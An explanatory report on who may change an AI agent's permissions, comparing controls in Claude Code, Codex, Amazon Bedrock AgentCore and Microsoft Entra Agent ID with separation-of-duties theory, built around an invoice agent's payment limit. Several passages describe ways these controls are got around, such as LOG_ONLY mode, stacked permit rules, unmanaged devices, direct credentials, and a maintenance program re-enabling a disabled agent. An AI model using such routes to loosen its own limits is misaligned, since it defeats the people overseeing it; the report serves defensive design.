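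Some changes made from the console also need each user's consent, including changes to hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work, and to settings that redirect network traffic or weaken the sandbox. Claude Code shows the user a dialog and closes if they decline. This gives users some protection against an Owner, or an intruder with an Owner's account, who tries to run commands on every employee's computer. It is a weak check on the policy itself because permission rules do not trigger the dialog, and in automated runs, where Claude Code cannot show it, the new settings apply for that run anyway.

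### Requirements and defaults in Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two types of settings that administrators can apply to Codex. Requirements are settings that users cannot override, while managed defaults set the starting values for each session. Users can change a default during a session, but Codex restores it the next time it starts.

Codex takes requirements from OpenAI's cloud service, device management and a system file named `requirements.toml`, in descending order of priority, and merges them field by field. If the cloud policy specifies only which sandbox modes are available, a system file can still specify which approval settings users may choose. An Owner's unrelated edit would therefore displace only the same field in the device policy, rather than the whole policy as in the Claude Code example.

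Suppose the distributor's administrator saves these requirements:

```
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
```

Suppose an engineer starts Codex with `--ask-for-approval never` to avoid approval prompts. If `never` is not on the administrator's list of permitted values, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the engineer. If the administrator has only set `on-request` as a managed default, the engineer can turn off the prompts during the session.

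Administrators can also write rules for particular commands, but these can only forbid a command or make Codex ask before running it. Permission to run a command without asking comes from the user. When a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex saves the choice in the user's own rules file, according to OpenAI. If more than one rule matches a command, Codex applies the most restrictive. For example, if the user has allowed `git push`, which uploads code changes, but the administrator's rule for it is "prompt", Codex will ask every time.

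The restriction matters if someone takes over an administrator's account. The intruder could delete the restrictive rules, but could not write a central command rule that pre-approves a dangerous command on every employee's computer. Claude Code's managed settings, by contrast, can contain allow rules, which spare users many prompts but let one Owner grant a permission to the whole company.

Project settings in Codex can also loosen restrictions, so they load only when the user trusts the project. The agent cannot edit them in the default sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the project's `.codex` folder among the paths that stay read-only even though the agent can write to the rest of the project. The distributor's limit file is not protected this way unless someone adds the protection.

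A person needs a Codex administrator permission to edit the cloud policy. The policy can differ between groups of users, so the order of the policies matters. According to *Managed configuration*, Codex applies only the first matching group's rules and does not fill gaps from later ones. OpenAI's help page *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes a more flexible arrangement, in which Codex works through the policies from top to bottom and can apply several to the same person. If a matching policy has the option "Stops after match", Codex skips everything below it, including the baseline for the whole workspace.

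An administrator can exempt a group from the baseline without editing it. For example, if the distributor's baseline requires a prompt before any code upload, an administrator can add a policy for engineers at the top of the list, select "Stops after match" and leave out command rules. The engineers will no longer get the prompt, even though the requirement still appears in the baseline. Administrators can preview the result for an affected user before saving, which is a better check than reading the policies one at a time.

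The same requirements can also constrain who reviews approval requests, including whether an AI reviewer does so, and give that reviewer company-specific instructions.

### Permissions written as code

Both coding agents apply their policies on the user's computer. A cloud service can instead check an agent's actions on a server that the user does not control. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes one such service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A policy engine attached to a gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request. Administrators write the policies in Cedar, a language for access rules, or in ordinary English, which the service automatically converts to Cedar.

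Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, a technical article from the preview period, includes a rule that permits refunds below a set amount. The distributor's limit would look much the same:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_invoice",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"distributor-gateway"
) when { context.input.amount <= 5000 };
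```

The word `principal` on its own covers any caller, so this rule lets any caller that reaches the gateway pay an invoice of up to $5,000. The company could limit the rule to the invoice agent by naming it there. The gateway reads the amount from the payment request.

AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* separates using a policy from changing it. The gateway runs under an execution role, which can evaluate policies and call tools. Administrators use a management role, which can create, update and delete policies, policy engines and gateways. AWS recommends keeping the two roles separate, but its sample management role includes all the administrative permissions, so a person who holds it can write a rule, put it into force and reconfigure the gateway that enforces it. Whoever assigns these permissions can split the management role, because each operation has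 its own permission.

Two more permissions limit which gateways a policy can cover, similar to the role ranges in ARBAC97. An administrator needs one to write policies for a particular gateway and the other to write policies that cover gateways by wildcard. The distributor could let the engineer write rules for the payment gateway but not a rule that covers every gateway the company runs.

Someone who can create policies can raise the limit without editing the existing rule. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, so the engineer could add a second permit rule with a limit of $25,000. A manager who checks only the original rule would still see a limit of $5,000.

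A firmer design puts the ceiling in a forbid rule:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_invoice",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"distributor-gateway"
) when { context.input.amount > 5000 };
```

The company could then let the engineer create policies but not update or delete them. The engineer could add permit rules for new suppliers or tools, but none of them would allow a payment above $5,000. The engineer must also be unable to reconfigure the gateway, because AgentCore has a test mode, LOG_ONLY, in which the gateway evaluates requests without blocking any. If someone leaves the gateway in that mode or switches it back, the agent can exceed every limit while the policy text still looks correct.

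AWS makes these duties harder to separate because an administrator who creates or updates a policy also needs permission to call the gateway. AWS requires this because it validates the rule against the gateway's available actions. On a gateway that accepts AWS credentials, the same permission lets a person call tools. An administrator could therefore write a rule in their own favor and then make the payment, unless another rule prevents it. The distributor would want a forbid rule that stops policy administrators from making payments, and would want someone else to control that rule.

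### When the policy does not arrive

If a network failure keeps a central policy from reaching the software that enforces it, the product can either run without the policy (failing open) or stop until the policy arrives (failing closed).

By default, Claude Code usually starts even when it cannot fetch an organization's settings from the console. It checks for them at startup and, if the request fails, uses the copy saved after the last successful one. On a computer that has never received the settings, it normally starts without them and displays a warning, though any policy on the device still applies. Even with a working connection, a first session can open shortly before the settings arrive and run briefly without restrictions. Anthropic can also require an organization's settings before a session starts, in which case a developer whose computer has neither the settings nor a recent copy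 cannot begin.

Administrators can choose the stricter behavior with a setting named `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which makes Claude Code close if it cannot get fresh settings at startup. They should also deliver this setting through device management, because a new computer has not yet received it from the console. While the connection to Anthropic is down, nobody can start a session. The setting applies only at startup. If an hourly check fails during a session, Claude Code keeps running with the settings it already has. A running session can therefore keep a permission for up to an hour after an Owner withdraws it, or longer if the checks fail.

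If a policy file on the device is not valid JSON (the text format these settings use), Claude Code does not start. If only some entries are wrong, it usually drops them and keeps the rest. When it cannot read a list of deny rules at all, it also withholds the allow rules beside them, so that the permissions never apply without their restrictions. If an administrator protects the policy file by making it readable only by the system's root account, Claude Code cannot read it, because it runs under the user's account. Anthropic says that sessions then start without the file's rules.

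OpenAI describes delivery of Codex's cloud requirements as "best-effort". Codex uses a saved copy if it is valid and unexpired. Otherwise it tries several times to fetch a new one, and continues without the requirements if it can't. *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of the project's change history, includes a January note to switch from this behavior, known as failing open, to failing closed. OpenAI says changes apply to matching users as soon as they are saved, but a computer with an unexpired copy may keep the old rules for a while. An organization that depends on these rules can check what its installed version does by disconnecting a test computer and clearing the saved copy.

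According to AWS's documentation, AgentCore fails closed if the gateway's execution role lacks the permissions to evaluate policies, so the gateway denies every tool call, even those that a permit rule would allow. The distributor's invoices would then go unpaid until someone corrected the role. For a payment limit, this is probably better than failing open, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. In LOG_ONLY mode, a missing permission can go unnoticed until someone turns enforcement on.

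### Second approvers, logs and ways around the policy

None of the three companies describes requiring a second person to approve a policy change before it takes effect. An Owner of a Claude Code organization saves the new settings, and users' computers fetch them. A Codex administrator does the same on OpenAI's policy page. AgentCore validates a new policy automatically, and AWS shows the policy becoming active as soon as it passes. The validation can catch a rule that refers to a tool the gateway does not have, but not a change to a $5,000 limit that the finance director wanted to keep.

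A company that wants a second approver has to add one outside the product. AWS recommends keeping Cedar policies in version control, which records each edit and can require a colleague's review. OpenAI advises treating its device policies like any other setting under change control. Anyone who can edit the live policy directly can skip either kind of review.

Claude Code's documentation is the most specific about records of changes. For each change to the console settings, Anthropic logs the type of action, the account and device that made it, and references to the old and new values. Customers get these records through an audit export or a compliance interface, but must first ask their Anthropic account team for access. The distributor should request access before it needs to investigate something. A company can also use a hook to log edits to settings files on a computer, but the hook does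 not run when settings arrive from the console and cannot block a managed change.

OpenAI's instructions for managed configuration recommend regularly comparing local settings with the central policy, but do not describe a log of changes to that policy. AgentCore's gateway can log the requests it handles, which shows what the agent did but not who changed its limit. To see who made a change, AWS customers normally use CloudTrail, a separate AWS service that records administrative operations in an account.

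Someone who controls the computer has several ways around a coding agent's policy. Anthropic calls its console settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and says that users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights. For example, Claude Code doesn't request the organization's settings when a user points it at a different model provider. An automated job may miss them by accident if it uses a key from Anthropic's developer console, because that key belongs to a separate organization with its own settings. Policies on managed devices are stronger, but an employee with administrator rights can edit them, and the changes last until the device management software restores the policy. The settings also restrict only Claude Code, so the engineer can still open the limit file in an ordinary text editor.

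Codex has similar limits. Its code is open source, so a person who can install software could build a version without the checks. Administrators can also vary sandbox settings by computer name, for example with a looser setting for development servers, but OpenAI warns against treating a name as proof of a device's identity. An employee who can rename a laptop might get the looser setting.

A user cannot change AgentCore's policy by tampering with a laptop, because the gateway runs in Amazon's cloud. The company's AWS account administrators could change it, however, because they can give themselves the management role. The gateway also checks only requests that pass through it. If the invoice agent has its own credential for the payment service, it can make a $25,000 payment directly, and the Cedar rule will not apply. To prevent this, the distributor would have to withdraw that credential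 or set the same limit in the payment service.

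## Dividing decision rights inside an organization

These products let the distributor restrict who can decide on the $25,000 limit, but the distributor has to choose who those people should be. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly by asking how companies stop managers from spending other people's money badly.

### Who proposes and who decides

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how large organizations survive when the people who run them bear little of the cost of their mistakes. A manager who buys the wrong machine, for example, still receives a salary, while the shareholders lose money. They answered that these organizations divide a decision into four steps and do not leave all four to one person. The steps are initiation (making a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying out the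 chosen proposals), and monitoring (measuring how well the decision makers did and rewarding them accordingly).

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". When the people who manage a decision do not bear most of its financial consequences, somebody else should control it. At the distributor, the steps could fall to these people:

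| Step | What it involves for the invoice limit | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Proposing $25,000 and writing the new rule | Accounts-payable manager and engineer |
| Ratification | Accepting, narrowing or rejecting the proposal | Finance director |
| Implementation | Loading the rule into the payment service | Security administrator |
| Monitoring | Reviewing payments between $5,000 and $25,000 and judging whether the change was worthwhile | Finance director |

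Raising the agent's payment limit shortens the accounts-payable manager's queue, but the company loses the money if the agent pays a false $20,000 invoice. This conflict matters even if the manager is honest. In *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Ma and Shleifer (2025) list both low effort and self-dealing among the conflicts between managers and shareholders. A busy department's wish to stop checking invoices is closer to low effort.

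Monitoring is easy to confuse with enforcement. The payment service enforces the limit by comparing each payment with it, so even when the service works correctly, it will pay a false invoice for $20,000 once the limit is $25,000. Monitoring is how the company finds out that the limit was a mistake. Companies forget this step most easily because the agent works just as well without it.

Fama and Jensen recommend a fairly loose separation. They expect the same people to initiate and implement a decision, so the engineer could write the new rule and load it if someone else ratified it and checked the results. A person can also manage some decisions and control others. They rule out giving one person exclusive management and control of the same decision. They compare this with an auditing rule that whoever bills customers should not also receive or record the payments.

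Fama and Jensen also describe organizations in which one person should hold all the decision rights. In what they call a noncomplex organization, one or a few people have the detailed knowledge that decisions require, and that knowledge is hard to pass on. If those people also own the business, they bear the losses from their own mistakes. The owner of a ten-person distributor who knows every supplier can sensibly set the agent's limit alone, because a second approver would add delay without protecting anyone. Size is an imperfect guide to complexity. Fama and Jensen count even small research universities as complex, while they say large mutual funds are often noncomplex. They also expect small nonprofits to separate management from control, since the staff of a charity do not bear its losses.

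The 400-person distributor is complex in this sense. The manager knows which suppliers send large invoices, the engineer knows how the software applies a rule, and the finance director knows how much money the company can afford to lose. Letting the manager and the engineer make the proposal uses what they know. The director must then ratify it, which limits the damage if their interests differ from the company's.

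The evidence for this theory is indirect. Fama and Jensen point out that large corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits all separate management from control in similar ways, and they infer that the separation helps such organizations survive. This is a good reason to take the theory seriously, but it does not show how many bad decisions the separation prevents, and setting a limit on an AI agent is a much smaller decision than the investments they had in mind. Some of the checking may also happen without any formal role. Colleagues can easily learn about each other's work, and a clerk who sees the agent's payments every day may notice a problem long before the finance director does.

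### Formal and real authority

The finance director's consent protects the company only if the director can judge what the engineer has written. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to do so if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. The superior then approves whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

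In their model, there are several possible projects, which all look the same until somebody investigates them. The superior learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each has a favorite. The superior's own favorite is worth *B* to the superior, and the subordinate's favorite is worth a fraction α of that on average. If the superior is informed, the superior's favorite goes ahead. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal. If neither is, nothing happens. The superior can therefore expect

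`E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of investigating`

Suppose the engineer prefers a single $25,000 limit for every supplier because it is easy to write, while the director, if fully informed, would want it only for ten long-standing suppliers. Suppose also, for illustration, that the director understands 20% of such proposals well enough to judge them (*E* = 0.2), the engineer understands 90% (*e* = 0.9), and the two prefer the same option 60% of the time (α = 0.6, in the simplest version of the model). The director then decides 20% of cases from their own knowledge, the engineer's proposal goes through in 72%, and nobody proposes anything in the remaining 8%.

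If the company gave the engineer the formal right to decide, and both people investigated as much as before, the result would change only when both were informed and disagreed, which happens in about 7% of cases (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4). On these numbers, the director's right to refuse makes little difference. Making the director better informed would do more than adding another signature from someone who understands the policy no better.

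The model understates the risk of deferring on a payment limit because it assumes that accepting a serious proposal never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, whereas a badly written limit can lose money. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the options would cause a loss, an uninformed superior can still use formal authority by withholding consent until the subordinate provides information that rules that option out. This works for what they call hard information, which the superior can verify at no cost.

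The director could ask for something similar without learning to read access rules. The engineer could run last quarter's invoices through the proposed rule and list every payment that would have skipped human review, with its supplier and amount. If the director expected ten suppliers and the list has 300, the mistake is obvious. An assurance that "the rule only affects trusted suppliers" is soft information that the director would have to take on faith.

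Aghion and Tirole find that superiors are more likely to approve a decision after a cursory look when it is urgent or when they are overloaded. They mention external thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they become involved only once it is finished. A finance director who first sees the new policy on the afternoon before it goes live is in much the same position.

In the model, closer checking can also make a subordinate who expects to be overruled put less work into finding good proposals. If the director has twice replaced an engineer's carefully designed limits for each supplier, the engineer may not bother a third time. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everybody knows in advance which action is wrong and more checking improves behavior. Agent permissions involve both kinds of case. The company can check as strictly as it likes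 that nobody has exempted the agent from the approved supplier list, but it should leave the engineer some freedom in designing a better rule.

They also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the activity later at some cost. This suits permissions whose effects the company can undo, such as read access to a supplier's public catalog. It suits the invoice limit less well, because revoking the permission doesn't recover money the agent has already paid.

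### Owners, sponsors, managers and administrators in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft sells a system that assigns some of these powers to named roles. Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own account, called an agent identity, in a company's directory of users and software. Administrators create these identities from a template called a blueprint. Microsoft separates technical administration from business accountability, as follows:

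| Role | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Change the agent's settings and credentials; appoint owners and sponsors; disable, re-enable, restore or permanently delete the agent | Manage agents that they do not own |
| Sponsor | Request access for the agent; disable it or delete it recoverably; change its sponsors | Change its settings; re-enable or restore it |
| Manager | Request access for the agent's user account, if it has one | Modify or delete the agent |
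| Agent ID Administrator | Manage all agent identities; appoint owners and sponsors | Set company-wide sign-in rules or create access packages without a further role |

Each agent identity needs at least one sponsor at creation, while owners and managers are optional. At the distributor, the engineer would naturally be the owner and the accounts-payable manager would be the sponsor.

Microsoft's documentation originally said that sponsors could enable agents as well as disable them. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to that documentation, shows that the company corrected this in September 2026. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake has to ask an owner or administrator to restore it. This restriction is reasonable for the invoice agent, since an unnecessary stop delays some payments, while an unwise restart might send money to the wrong account. But if the manager,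 as sponsor, disables the agent after some strange payments, the engineer can turn it on again without the manager's consent.

The sponsor also has a mixed job in Fama and Jensen's terms, because requesting access for the agent is initiation and deciding whether the agent still needs it is part of monitoring. The accounts-payable manager, who wants the higher limit, would therefore be the first to judge whether the agent should keep it. The distributor would also need the finance director, or someone else outside the department, to take part in that decision.

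The default settings can weaken the division further. When a person creates an agent identity or blueprint through an application and names no sponsor, that person becomes the sponsor. Microsoft also makes a developer who creates a blueprint its owner, so an engineer who accepts the defaults can end up with both roles on the blueprint. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the documentation, describes an optional setting that lets any user in a company's directory create blueprints. An agent can also have too many sponsors. The limit is 100, including as many as five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. A company that names a large department as sponsor meets the requirement without making anyone in particular responsible.

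The central administrator role deserves at least as much care. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes a flaw that let people with this role take control of software accounts that were not agents. Microsoft had finished fixing the flaw by April 9, 2026.

### Software as an owner

An agent's owner can be another program. Microsoft allows a service principal, the directory's term for an account that belongs to software, to own an agent identity, so that another service can modify or delete agents without a person's involvement. This is useful for a company that creates and retires hundreds of agents. A program can therefore also hold administrative authority over an agent, including the power to replace its credentials and appoint other owners.

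Suppose the distributor's engineer sets up a maintenance program as a second owner and has it restart any agent that stops working. The accounts-payable manager disables the invoice agent because of a suspicious payment, and the program turns it back on a few minutes later, even though nobody chose to overrule the manager. An attacker who controlled the program could do the same deliberately, or could add an owner of their own.

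To know who can change the invoice agent, the company has to identify the agent's owners and, where an owner is software, the people and systems that control that software. If an AI agent can give that software instructions, the AI agent may have an owner's powers too. Microsoft allows only users and groups of users to be sponsors, which keeps a person on record as accountable, but an owner can change the sponsors.

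### Who approves an agent's access

Sponsors and owners can request access, but someone else approves the request. Microsoft groups access into access packages, which can contain group memberships, directory roles and permissions to call other programs. An administrator or delegated access package manager decides what each package contains, who may request it and how approval works. The company can require one, two or three stages of approval and choose the approvers for each.

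The distributor could use this for the invoice limit if its payment service allows payments up to $25,000 for any account in a given security group. An administrator would put that group into an access package, name the finance director as approver and set the access to last six months. The manager, as sponsor, would request the package, and the agent would join the group once the director approved. Near the end of the six months, Microsoft notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension, and the agent loses the access if the sponsor does nothing.

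This arrangement won't work if the distributor's finance software stores the limit as an SAP role or other application role, because agents cannot receive those through a package. The agent can submit a request itself, which is harmless as long as a person who understands the request has to approve it. Whoever manages the package can replace the finance director with a more lenient approver, so the director needs to know who manages it.

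Some permissions bypass packages. Agents can inherit permissions to act for users from their blueprint, and an administrator can let them inherit all such permissions that the blueprint receives for a given application. If someone later adds one to the blueprint, those agents receive it without a separate request for each agent. Microsoft recommends starting with a short, explicit list instead, and it blocks agents from inheriting some highly privileged permissions.

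### When a sponsor leaves

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a sponsor leaves the company. In its overview of agent governance, Microsoft says that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. But in its instructions for lifecycle workflows, which automate the steps a company takes when employees move or leave, Microsoft lists the transfer as a task that an administrator selects. Simform, a consultancy that sells help with these systems, adds that the task works only if the directory records the sponsor's manager, and that Microsoft documents no fallback if it doesn't.

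Microsoft warns that, without workflows to notify people, sponsorship passes to a manager who may not know about it. If the accounts-payable manager resigned, the finance director could become the invoice agent's sponsor without learning that the agent exists in that form, and would later both request and approve its access. The distributor can test its own setup by creating a test agent with a test sponsor and then running that sponsor through the normal leaving process.

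Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* advises companies to decide before deployment who fills each role, how sponsorship transfers and who approves requests. People from different departments have to agree on these decisions before the software can record them.

### Candidates for the final say

The department that uses the agent has a strong claim to decide, because it knows the work. Accounts-payable staff know, for example, that one supplier always bills in round numbers and that another recently changed its bank. The department can also decide quickly. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a decision is better left with a subordinate when it matters a great deal to the subordinate and relatively little to the superior, or when the superior can trust the subordinate's choice. They cite purchasing and manufacturing as decisions that companies often leave to divisions.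 But a department sees the hours it saves more clearly than the losses it might cause elsewhere, and it may ask for a broad credential because that is the fastest way to get the agent working.

A security team is better placed to see those wider effects because it knows what else a credential opens and how an attacker might combine several harmless-looking permissions. But it gains nothing from faster payments and is blamed for a breach, so it has reason to refuse or delay requests. It also has no special knowledge of whether $25,000 is a sensible amount to pay a packaging supplier without review. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, interviewed in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), calls it a mistake to make security the default owner of business decisions, which he says happens when a company names nobody else. He would have the business leader who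 approved an agent's use answer for the outcome, while the chief information security officer (CISO) controls what the agent can access and how quickly the company can stop it.

Many companies send decisions about agent permissions to a central AI committee with members from legal, security, finance and the business. The committee can apply one standard everywhere and weigh effects that no single department would notice. One weakness is that it can be slow. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports on AWS interviews with 154 executives at 128 organizations. Some of those organizations still used review processes designed for six-month projects, and some teams stopped asking for approval when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for it. AWS sells services these teams would use, so it has an interest in quick approvals, but it is plausible that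 long waits discourage teams from seeking approval.

Committees can also examine proposals less carefully than one person would. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if five superiors share the benefit of a good decision equally, each receives a fifth of it and may leave the investigating to the others. A committee can be more careful than one person when the investigation is too much work for one person to do alone. If the members want different things, each has more reason to study the proposal, but a skillful subordinate may be able to play them off against each other. For example, a manager could tell finance that security is comfortable with the new limit, and tell security that finance has asked for it.

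The platform team, the engineers who run the software that the company's agents share, can usually change an agent's permissions whether or not anyone has authorized it to decide. It knows what a rule will do in practice, can test it, and can apply it consistently across many agents. But the team often already writes and installs the rules. If it also has the final say, it both manages and controls the same decision, which Fama and Jensen warn against. The team may also judge itself by how many departments use its agents, and a mistake in a shared rule affects all of those departments.

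The finance director has the best claim to set the invoice limit, because the director answers for the company's money and doesn't benefit directly from a shorter queue. To decide well, the director will need evidence from the manager and the engineer. The security administrator should be able to refuse an unsafe way of implementing the change, such as giving the agent the manager's login, without having to decide how much the company should risk on each invoice. The engineer can write the rule. A committee would add little to this decision, but it could usefully decide in advance who must approve each kind of change.

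The Brazilian bank Bradesco does something similar for whole AI projects. Markovic describes a classification tree with questions about whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers determines a risk level and a set of controls. A version for the distributor could let the department approve read-only access on its own and send requests for anything that moves money to the finance director. It would be only as reliable as the answers, and a manager in a hurry has a reason to describe a request as low-risk.

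### Surveys of who is responsible

Many companies have not assigned these roles clearly. In 2026, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked more than 3,400 people who in their organization would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or made a serious mistake. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the CISO (13%). Another 20% did not know. In ISACA's European results, 38% named the board or an executive, and 20% again did not know. The question covered AI systems of every kind and concerned responsibility after the event, not control over permissions. A board may be responsible for a bad payment even if none of its members know who can raise the agent's payment limit.

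Most surveys specifically about AI agents come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, working with companies that sell agent security. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which found that ownership of how agents log in and what they can access is fragmented. The article's full headline adds "At most companies, nobody knows", which goes further than that finding, since several teams may each know their part. The security vendor Aembit commissioned the survey, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026).

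A later survey from the same association asked about ownership more directly. Zenity (2026), the vendor that took part, gives the sample as 445 IT and security professionals. According to the press release on Business Wire, only 15% of respondents said that 76% to 100% of their agents had defined ownership. The other 85% could include companies with owners for three-quarters of their agents as well as companies with none, so it is not the share of agents without an owner. The same release reports that 54% of organizations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range too wide to distinguish a company with one forgotten experiment from one with a serious problem.

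The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* covers a third survey, commissioned by the vendor Token Security, of 418 IT and security professionals. All three vendors benefit if companies believe they have lost track of their agents. The respondents also work in IT and security, so they may not know how a finance department, for example, manages its own agent. The surveys agree closely enough to make it plausible that unclear ownership is a common problem, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

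Companies have been giving agents more authority. Zorz reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said their organizations let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Each of those organizations changed what its AI may do, but the figure doesn't show who agreed to the change. Asked for their two main controls on AI, only about a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent is permitted to do, the least common answer. Nandakumara's explanation is that companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, and then rarely do.

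## Separating the author, the approver and the person who activates a change

Once the distributor has chosen the finance director as approver, it has to state the separation of duties as a constraint that software checks before a change takes effect. In the simplest case, the software rejects a change if the same person wrote and approved it. This idea is much older than AI agents, which complicate it mainly because one person can control two different accounts.

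### From two keys to certified procedures

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for computer protection. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Different people, organizations or programs can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a weapons system that fires only if two people give the correct command.

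A two-key rule can therefore protect the distributor from honest mistakes as well as theft. The director may notice that the engineer typed 250000 instead of 25000, and a fraudulent email may fool only one of them. The rule is useless if the engineer knows the director's password.

David Clark and David Wilson gave the idea a form closer to bookkeeping in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems mostly tried to stop people from reading secrets, while businesses worried more about people altering records. In the Clark–Wilson model, users never edit important data directly. They run programs called transformation procedures, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Somebody has to certify each procedure, which means checking that it does only what it should. Whoever can certify a procedure may not execute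 it:

`if u can certify procedure p, then u cannot execute p`

Without this rule, someone could certify a crooked payment program and then use it. At the distributor, the procedure is the agent's payment routine and its limit. The finance director certifies it by approving the limit, so the director should not be able to submit invoices to the agent. The accounts-payable manager, whose staff submit the invoices, should not be able to approve the limit. The company needs to separate the people who change a permission from those who use it, in addition to separating the author of a change from its approver.

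Nash and Poland described a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions that had a sensible separation policy but did not meet the Clark–Wilson rules.

Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, asked what should happen when programs take over decisions from clerks and supervisors. He wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a payment, with no programmer able to modify all three. The separation would then apply to the people who write, maintain and install the software. He disagreed with some people who argued that one program could do all three steps as long as its programmer did not also run it. With the invoice agent, no clerk looks at a $4,000 invoice any more, so the checks that employees once made on each other's payments now depend on who can change the agent.

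### Three constraints on the invoice limit

Static separation means that nobody holds both roles:

`for every person u: u does not hold both "author" and "approver"`

*The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) defines the constraint this way for two roles. For more than two, the constraint sets the smallest number of people who may hold all the roles between them. If the distributor sets that number at three for author, approver and activator, nobody can hold two of these roles.

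Static separation is easy to audit because the list of role assignments shows whether the company complies, even before anyone proposes a change. It is also rigid. If the finance director is on vacation and the only other person who understands the policy is a senior engineer who writes rules, nobody can approve a change. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, warned that a static rule for payments might cost a business more than the losses it prevents.

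It also has a less obvious gap. An engineer could draft the $25,000 limit on Monday, move to a job with the approver role on Tuesday, and approve the draft on Wednesday. The engineer would never have held both roles at once, but would still have written and approved the same change.

Dynamic separation lets people hold both roles but not use both on the same item:

`for every change c: author(c) ≠ approver(c)`

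As Ferraiolo and Kuhn point out, the software has to check each user's identity as well as their role. Two engineers with the same role can then approve each other's work but not their own. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (2015) bases the constraint on history. The system refuses a request if the same user has already carried out a different one of the separated actions on the same object. An engineer who drafts a change and then moves to a job with approval rights still can't approve that draft, because the system has a record that they wrote it.

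The company also has to decide what counts as the same item. Sandhu would stop a supervisor from approving checks for an account the supervisor opened, even though the check and the account are separate records. The person who adds a supplier to the distributor's approved list likewise should not approve a higher limit for that supplier. Software that compares names only within each record would miss these conflicts.

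Vendors may use "dynamic separation" to mean a weaker rule. *The Separation of Duty with Privilege Calculus* (2008) describes it as a limit on the roles someone can activate within or across sessions. If the limit covers only one session, an engineer can draft a change, log out, and log back in as an approver to approve it.

Dual authorization requires consent from two people:

`activate c only if at least two different authorized people have approved c`

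This constraint allows the engineer who wrote the change to be one of the two approvers. In that case the company gets only one independent judgment, as it would under dynamic separation. To get two, it must also require that neither approver wrote the change. Dynamic separation cannot replace the count of approvers, because the 2015 version only bars a person from taking a *different* action on the same item, so one person could approve twice.

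The table applies each constraint separately to attempts to raise the limit to $25,000. Here, dual authorization requires two approvers other than the author.

| Attempt | Static | Dynamic | Dual authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer drafts and approves | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Engineer drafts; a colleague who also writes rules approves | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked until another person approves |
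| Engineer drafts, changes jobs, then approves | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Engineer drafts; finance director approves | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked until another person approves |

For the distributor, dynamic separation is the sensible minimum. It closes the gap left by job changes and lets a deputy stand in for the director. The company could add a second approver for the largest increases to reduce the chance that one careless or corrupt approver lets a bad change through.

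### Whether activation needs a third person

In Sandhu's main example, a clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the check. The voucher lists each step and the role required for it. When someone completes a step, the system replaces the role with that person's name. After two steps, the list might read "prepare: Tom; approve: Dick; issue: clerk". If Tom then tries to issue the check, the system finds his name on the list and refuses.

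A policy change could work the same way, with the engineer drafting it, the director approving it and the security administrator activating it. But Fama and Jensen would let the engineer both draft and activate the change, provided someone else approved it. That is safe only if the engineer cannot activate a version other than the one the director approved.

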